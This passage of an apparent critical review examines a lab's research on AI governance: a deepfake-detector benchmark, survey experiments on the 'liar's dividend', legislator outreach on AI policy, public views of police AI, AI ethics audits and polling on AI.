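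Ten professional labelers first marked each item as real, fake or uncertain, without looking anything up. Researchers who knew the political context then reviewed every item that the labelers disagreed on or that any labeler had called real. They dropped items that were too ambiguous, so the test is probably somewhat easier than telling real from fake in practice.

The main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector gets 100%, and guessing gets 50%. These were the best results in each group:

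| Type of detector | Best AUC, images | Best AUC, videos |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | 74.78% | 73.67% |
| Government-funded | 57.23% | 65.95% |
| Commercial tool | 96.15% | 77.98% |
| General AI model | 96.63% | 85.28% |

The government-funded detectors came from a finished program of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and their developers had built them for older kinds of AI-generated images. Among general models, OpenAI's GPT-5 performed best on both images and videos.

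The nine commercial tools varied widely in performance. Four had an AUC above 94% on images, while one scored 39%, worse than guessing. Several vendors advertised accuracy above 98% or 99%, yet four of the tools classified fewer than 65% of the images correctly. Only three tools accepted videos, and all three did worse on them than on images by at least one important measure.

A tool with a high AUC can still give poor verdicts if its cutoff between "real" and "fake" is badly chosen. With a cutoff of 50%, GPT-5 passed 18% of the fake images and 37% of the fake videos as real. The commercial tool Hive Moderation had the best video AUC in its group but passed about two-thirds of the fake videos. Lin and colleagues describe this as a tendency to call real videos fake, but by their own numbers, it is a tendency to call fake videos real. An ordinary user has no good way to find a better cutoff,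 since that requires a set of similar items already known to be real or fake.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure here because most of the sample is fake. A program that labeled everything fake would have been correct for about 86% of the images and 82% of the videos. Four commercial tools were more accurate than that on images, but none were on videos.

The test's biggest weakness is its small number of real items. Lin and colleagues report 18 real images, but the accuracy figures for the general models imply 32. The academic detectors could judge only images in which software had found a face, and their scores imply that only 15 of these were real. With so few, the best academic AUC on images has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The gap between that detector and the best commercial tools is probably genuine, but the ranking of the academic detectors means little.

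The general models were also scored on a slightly different task from the one they were given. The prompt asked how likely an item was to be AI-generated, but the labelers' "fake" category included Photoshopped pictures, cartoons and memes, so a model could lose points for correctly recognising that a Photoshopped picture was not AI-generated. On the other hand, many of the fakes were already famous, and a model trained on reports debunking them might do worse on a new one.

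Lin and colleagues also draw too strong a conclusion from the dates of the fakes. In their sample, deepfake videos rose from 18.5% in 2018–2020 to 30.6% in 2024, which they attribute to easier access to tools such as Sora 2. But OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025, so it can't explain the rise. Other improved tools may well have contributed, but so could the lab's decision to start collecting in 2023, when recent fakes were the easiest to find.

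The tests of commercial tools all took place in September 2025. Vendors update these products often, so the scores reflect only their performance that month, and a buyer would need to rerun the tests.

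## Experiments, interviews and surveys on officials and the public

GRAIL's directors mostly run experiments to study how people react to AI and to claims about it, which collections of laws and deepfakes can't show. They also interview practitioners and collect other researchers' polls.

### How the experiments work

In these experiments, researchers decide at random who gets which information. This makes the groups alike on average, in traits such as age and party and even in traits nobody measured. If their responses then differ by more than chance would explain, the information is very likely the cause. An ordinary poll can't support that conclusion, because people who have come across a piece of information usually differ in other ways from people who haven't.

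A survey experiment takes place inside a questionnaire. Researchers control exactly what respondents read, but they learn only what people say, usually within minutes of reading it. A field experiment takes place in people's normal life or work. For example, political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed about 75 legislators in a Southern state, each on four bills picked at random from 16 real bills in their legislature. He explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that this let him see how information changes a legislator's position. Field experiments capture real behavior, though often only simple acts that are easy to record.

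The directors' best-known experiments, on politicians and on legislators, began before GRAIL existed. Schiff's curriculum vitae lists talks on the first from 2020 and on the second from 2021. Data collection for a third experiment, on police use of AI, ended in January 2022, before the directors joined Purdue. The surveys and emails for these three studies all predate the lab's founding, except for two surveys from November 2022.

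### Can politicians gain by calling a true story fake?

Once people know fakes are common, a politician caught in a real scandal can claim the evidence is fake. Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of doing so the "liar's dividend". In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) used five online survey experiments with 15,287 American adults to test whether this benefit exists.

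Each respondent saw a real scandal about one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had made arguably insensitive or embarrassing remarks. The researchers chose politicians who were neither in office nor running for it, to avoid influencing real votes. In four of the five surveys, respondents then saw either no reply from the politician or one of two replies falsely calling the story misinformation. One reply stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. The researchers had written both replies and told respondents so at the end.

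Respondents rated on five-point scales whether they would support the politician, defend them, vote for them and donate to them. The researchers combined the four answers into an index of support. Two of the surveys also randomly varied whether people watched the scandal on video or read a transcript. This table gives the change in support compared with no reply, in standard deviations:

| False claim | Survey | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
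|---|---|---|---|
| Truth is hard to know | February 2021 | +0.19 | No clear effect |
| Truth is hard to know | November 2022 | +0.24 | No clear effect |
| Opponents are to blame | February 2021 | +0.15 | No clear effect |
| Opponents are to blame | November 2022 | +0.21 | +0.14 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a typical respondent from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. In the 2021 survey, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician. Among those who saw a false claim in reply, 32% to 34% said the same.

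The result for text is fairly solid, appearing in seven of eight comparisons across four surveys. The larger November 2022 survey exactly repeated the first on a different platform, though the same team ran both. The claims raised support even among members of the other party, where blaming opponents increased it by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 in the politician's own party.

The result for video is less certain. In 2021 the gap between text and video only just reached statistical significance, and by late 2022 blaming opponents also worked against video. Schiff and colleagues suggest several explanations, including the recent midterm elections and greater awareness of deepfakes. The share of respondents who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two surveys.

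The wording also differed between the two versions. The politician claimed that the video was a deepfake, which means somebody must have made one, but only had to deny the text story, which may be easier to believe. The last survey also came before easy AI video tools were widespread, so the finding that video evidence mostly holds up against such claims needs a new test.

A fifth survey, of 2,996 people in October 2021, raises a bigger problem for the idea of a liar's dividend. It compared the claim that truth is hard to know with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The claim beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations but the denial by only 0.06, and chance alone would produce a gap of 0.06 or more about one time in six.

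The liar's dividend is supposed to come from people's awareness of fakes. If it does, a claim of misinformation should work better than an ordinary lie, but the survey didn't establish this. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that today's dividend may be no larger than the one liars have always had. They also say that awareness of fakes may have made plain denials more effective. Purdue University's *Research on the “Liar’s Dividend” Gains Attention* mentions the comparisons with silence and apology but leaves out the one with denial.

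It is also unclear why the claims work. The earlier surveys found no consistent drop in belief in the scandal. One of the November 2022 surveys asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the remark, and belief fell from 44% to about 35%. The researchers also expected the claims to reduce trust in the media, but the claims had no clear effect on it compared with silence.

The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance but disclose several departures from them. For instance, they had planned to pool the text and video results but split them after suggestions from reviewers.

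Respondents saw the rebuttal right after the scandal and answered immediately, so the surveys can't show whether the gain would last a week or persist after further reporting. In one survey a fact-check removed the gain, but the gain had been only 0.08, so this was a weak test. All the scandals were about offensive remarks. Voters might react differently to a bribery case, or to a politician they currently support.

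### Do stories or expert information draw legislators to AI policy?

The legislator study was a field experiment. In late 2021, the directors and a nonpartisan AI think tank emailed about 7,300 state legislative offices, sending each office one of six messages at random. The messages contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank, and framed AI as a matter of either ethics or economic and technological competition. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Every email included an invitation to a webinar that December.

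The directors counted link clicks, webinar registrations and attendance. According to Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), stories raised engagement by 34% over the background-only emails, and expert information raised it by 28%. These are relative increases. If 10 of every 100 offices had responded to the background email, a 34% increase would bring that to 13 or 14. The ethical and economic framings did about equally well.

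The experiment is good evidence that a story can get a legislative office to look at AI policy, but not that stories change minds. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe stories as "at least as persuasive as expert information", but a click shows interest rather than agreement, and it may have come from an aide. The background email linked only to the think tank's website, so part of the increase in clicks may also be due to a more interesting link.

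*When tried and true advocacy strategies backfire* (2021) examined state legislators' responses to messages about public investment in childcare. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, stories could reduce legislators' support. This result and the earlier one could both be right, since a story can hold a legislator's attention without persuading them.

Offices also engaged more in states with better-resourced legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy. Schiff and Schiff point out that this is a problem for anyone trying to inform legislators, because offices in the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need the information most but were less likely to open it.

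In 2021 the ethical framing did as well as the economic one regardless of party, but that may change. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines how AI policy could become partisan, using a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The survey reached fewer than 2% of the country's state legislators, so the argument probably has to rely heavily on the case studies.

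### What shapes public views of police AI?

Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, asked whether people's views of police AI depend on who uses it, on whom, and how well prepared the agency is. The polling organisation Data for Progress recruited 4,198 respondents between November 2021 and January 2022, and the researchers weighted the answers to resemble those of likely voters. Each respondent read one of eight short descriptions of a planned AI tool, which randomly varied three features:

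- The agency was either the local sheriff's office or the FBI.
- The tool either predicted where crime would happen or reviewed cases for signs of misconduct by officers.
- The agency either admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully or said nothing about this.

Every version also warned that such systems may make errors and violate privacy.

Only the choice of agency made a clear difference overall. On a five-point scale, trust that the agency would use the tool responsibly was 0.27 points higher for the sheriff. Willingness to pay more tax for the tool was 0.14 points higher, and willingness to share personal data was 0.12 points higher. Support for the plan was only 0.07 points higher, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Average support was slightly below the midpoint for both agencies.

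Schiff and colleagues attribute the gap to "bureaucratic proximity", meaning that people trust officials who are closer to their community. Partisanship may explain it just as well. Republicans' trust was 0.64 points higher for the sheriff than for the FBI, while strong Democrats' trust was 0.09 points lower. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, and the two agencies differ in many ways besides how local they are. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that the word "sheriff" may have political connotations. An experiment that varied only how local the agency was, say by comparing city police with state police, would test their theory better.

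The main analysis also adjusts for respondents' feelings about the police, which the survey measured after they read the description. This is risky because the description could have changed those feelings. It seems to have done little harm, since the results were similar without any adjustment.

The researchers expected people to prefer AI that monitors officers over AI that predicts crime, but on average they found almost no difference. Republicans leaned towards AI that predicts crime and Democrats towards AI that detects misconduct. Democrats supported both uses more than Republicans did, even though they felt less warmly about the police. Black respondents were relatively less supportive of predictive policing, but the difference was barely significant and did not appear clearly in the questions on trust, tax or data.

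An agency's admission that it was unprepared also had no clear effect. Schiff and colleagues find this concerning because it suggests that the public may not hold agencies accountable for using tools they can't manage. But the admission was one sentence, and it followed a warning about errors and privacy that everyone had read. It may have been too mild to affect people's views, so the result is weak evidence that they don't care about competence.

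The plans were hypothetical, so respondents could support a tax without having to pay it. The experiment can't show how people would vote on a real police budget or whether they would hand over their data.

### Ethics audits and public trust

AI ethics auditors check an AI system or an organisation's handling of AI against set criteria, which may come from a law, an industry standard or the company's own principles. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 auditors at 23 organisations in seven countries when the field was new. Some audited their own employer's systems in industries such as finance and insurance, while others worked for consultancies, law firms or start-ups.

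Interviews suited the subject because there was little agreement on what an AI ethics audit should involve. The researchers found that auditors broadly followed the planning, performing and reporting stages of a financial audit. But the audits tended to lack outside reporting, measures of success and serious involvement of the people a system affects. By contrast, the IEEE 7010 standard, which Daniel Schiff had helped write, tells organisations to consult users and other affected people.

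Auditors concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability (whether people can understand why a system produced a result). Schiff and colleagues link this narrow focus to regulators' emphasis on technical risks. The auditors also described unclear rules, too few staff, poor data systems and trouble coordinating departments.

The interviews are good evidence of what auditors do and find difficult, but not of whether audits prevent harm. The researchers approached 100 people they had found through LinkedIn, organisations' websites and their own contacts, and about a third took part. All the interviewees worked in the private sector, so the study provides little evidence about journalists or civil society groups that investigate AI from outside. The interviews took place between April and August 2022, before the EU enacted its AI Act, and practice may have changed since.

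A separate project, so far known only from talks, examines whether ethics commitments and audits make the public trust AI more. The directors presented it with Tyler Girard and Alex Wilhelm at several conferences in 2024 and 2025, under titles such as "Certifying Trust", but Schiff's curriculum vitae doesn't list a published paper from it. The Quello Center's *AI Governance and Innovation* advertised a September 2026 talk by him at Michigan State University called "Does Responsible AI Pay? How Ethics Commitments Build Public Trust". The title suggests that commitments increase trust, but judging that result would require the sample, the effect size and the wording of the commitments.

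The audits discussed in the interviews were limited, so if the effect is real, people could end up trusting a system because of an audit that showed little about its safety. A useful experiment would test whether people can tell strong audits from weak ones.

Other AI experiments since the lab's founding are at a similar stage. Schiff's CV lists talks, but no published papers, on experiments about AI in political outreach, South Korean legislators' preferences for AI rules, and whether AI literacy leads people to take part in AI policy.

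### Making sense of the polls

Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports that Americans increasingly believe AI is having a negative impact on the world, while Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025) reports that more Americans expect AI to make things better than worse. These findings could both be accurate, since the first is about AI's current effect and the second is about what people expect.

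Even the answer options can change a survey's headline result. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours that up to about a fifth of people choose "Not sure" on some AI questions when Pew offers it. Suppose 42% of people are negative about AI, 38% are positive and 20% are unsure. If a second pollster drops the "Not sure" option and 13 of those 20 points go to the positive side, the same opinions produce a result of 51% positive and 49% negative.

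*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes further difficulties. Pollsters use different samples and question orders, and "AI" itself keeps changing. What people think about AI can also differ from how they feel about it and what they do. The review, co-written by GRAIL's directors and published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers mainly the United States and Britain.

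The reviewers found that use and awareness of AI were rising but uneven. Feelings about AI were mixed and perhaps leaned towards concern. Most people in North America and Europe didn't expect AI to take their own job in the next few years, but people generally thought AI was more likely to raise unemployment than lower it. People supported regulation but often had only low or moderate trust in companies or governments to manage AI well. People in China and India were often more optimistic than people in Western countries.

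Dreksler and colleagues also found that support for an AI system varies widely with its purpose. In the policing experiment, the tool's purpose made almost no difference on average, but both tools were for police use, and Democrats and Republicans leaned in opposite directions.

The review was not systematic, as it had no fixed procedure for finding and selecting studies, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed relevant polls. GRAIL and its partners are building AI SHARE, the AI Survey Hub for Attitudes and Research Exchange, partly to make better reviews possible. By January 2025 it held about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, sorted by features such as topic and method. The vast majority of questions in its public opinion surveys were about what people know or believe, rather than what they feel or do.

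The hub would let researchers see how others had worded a question and reuse the wording, so that a change in the answers would be more likely to reflect a change in opinion. It can't make old polls comparable if their questions differed. The collection described in the review stopped at 2023, so it missed most of the period in which AI chatbots became part of everyday life. AI SHARE was not yet public when the review came out and still appears to be under development.
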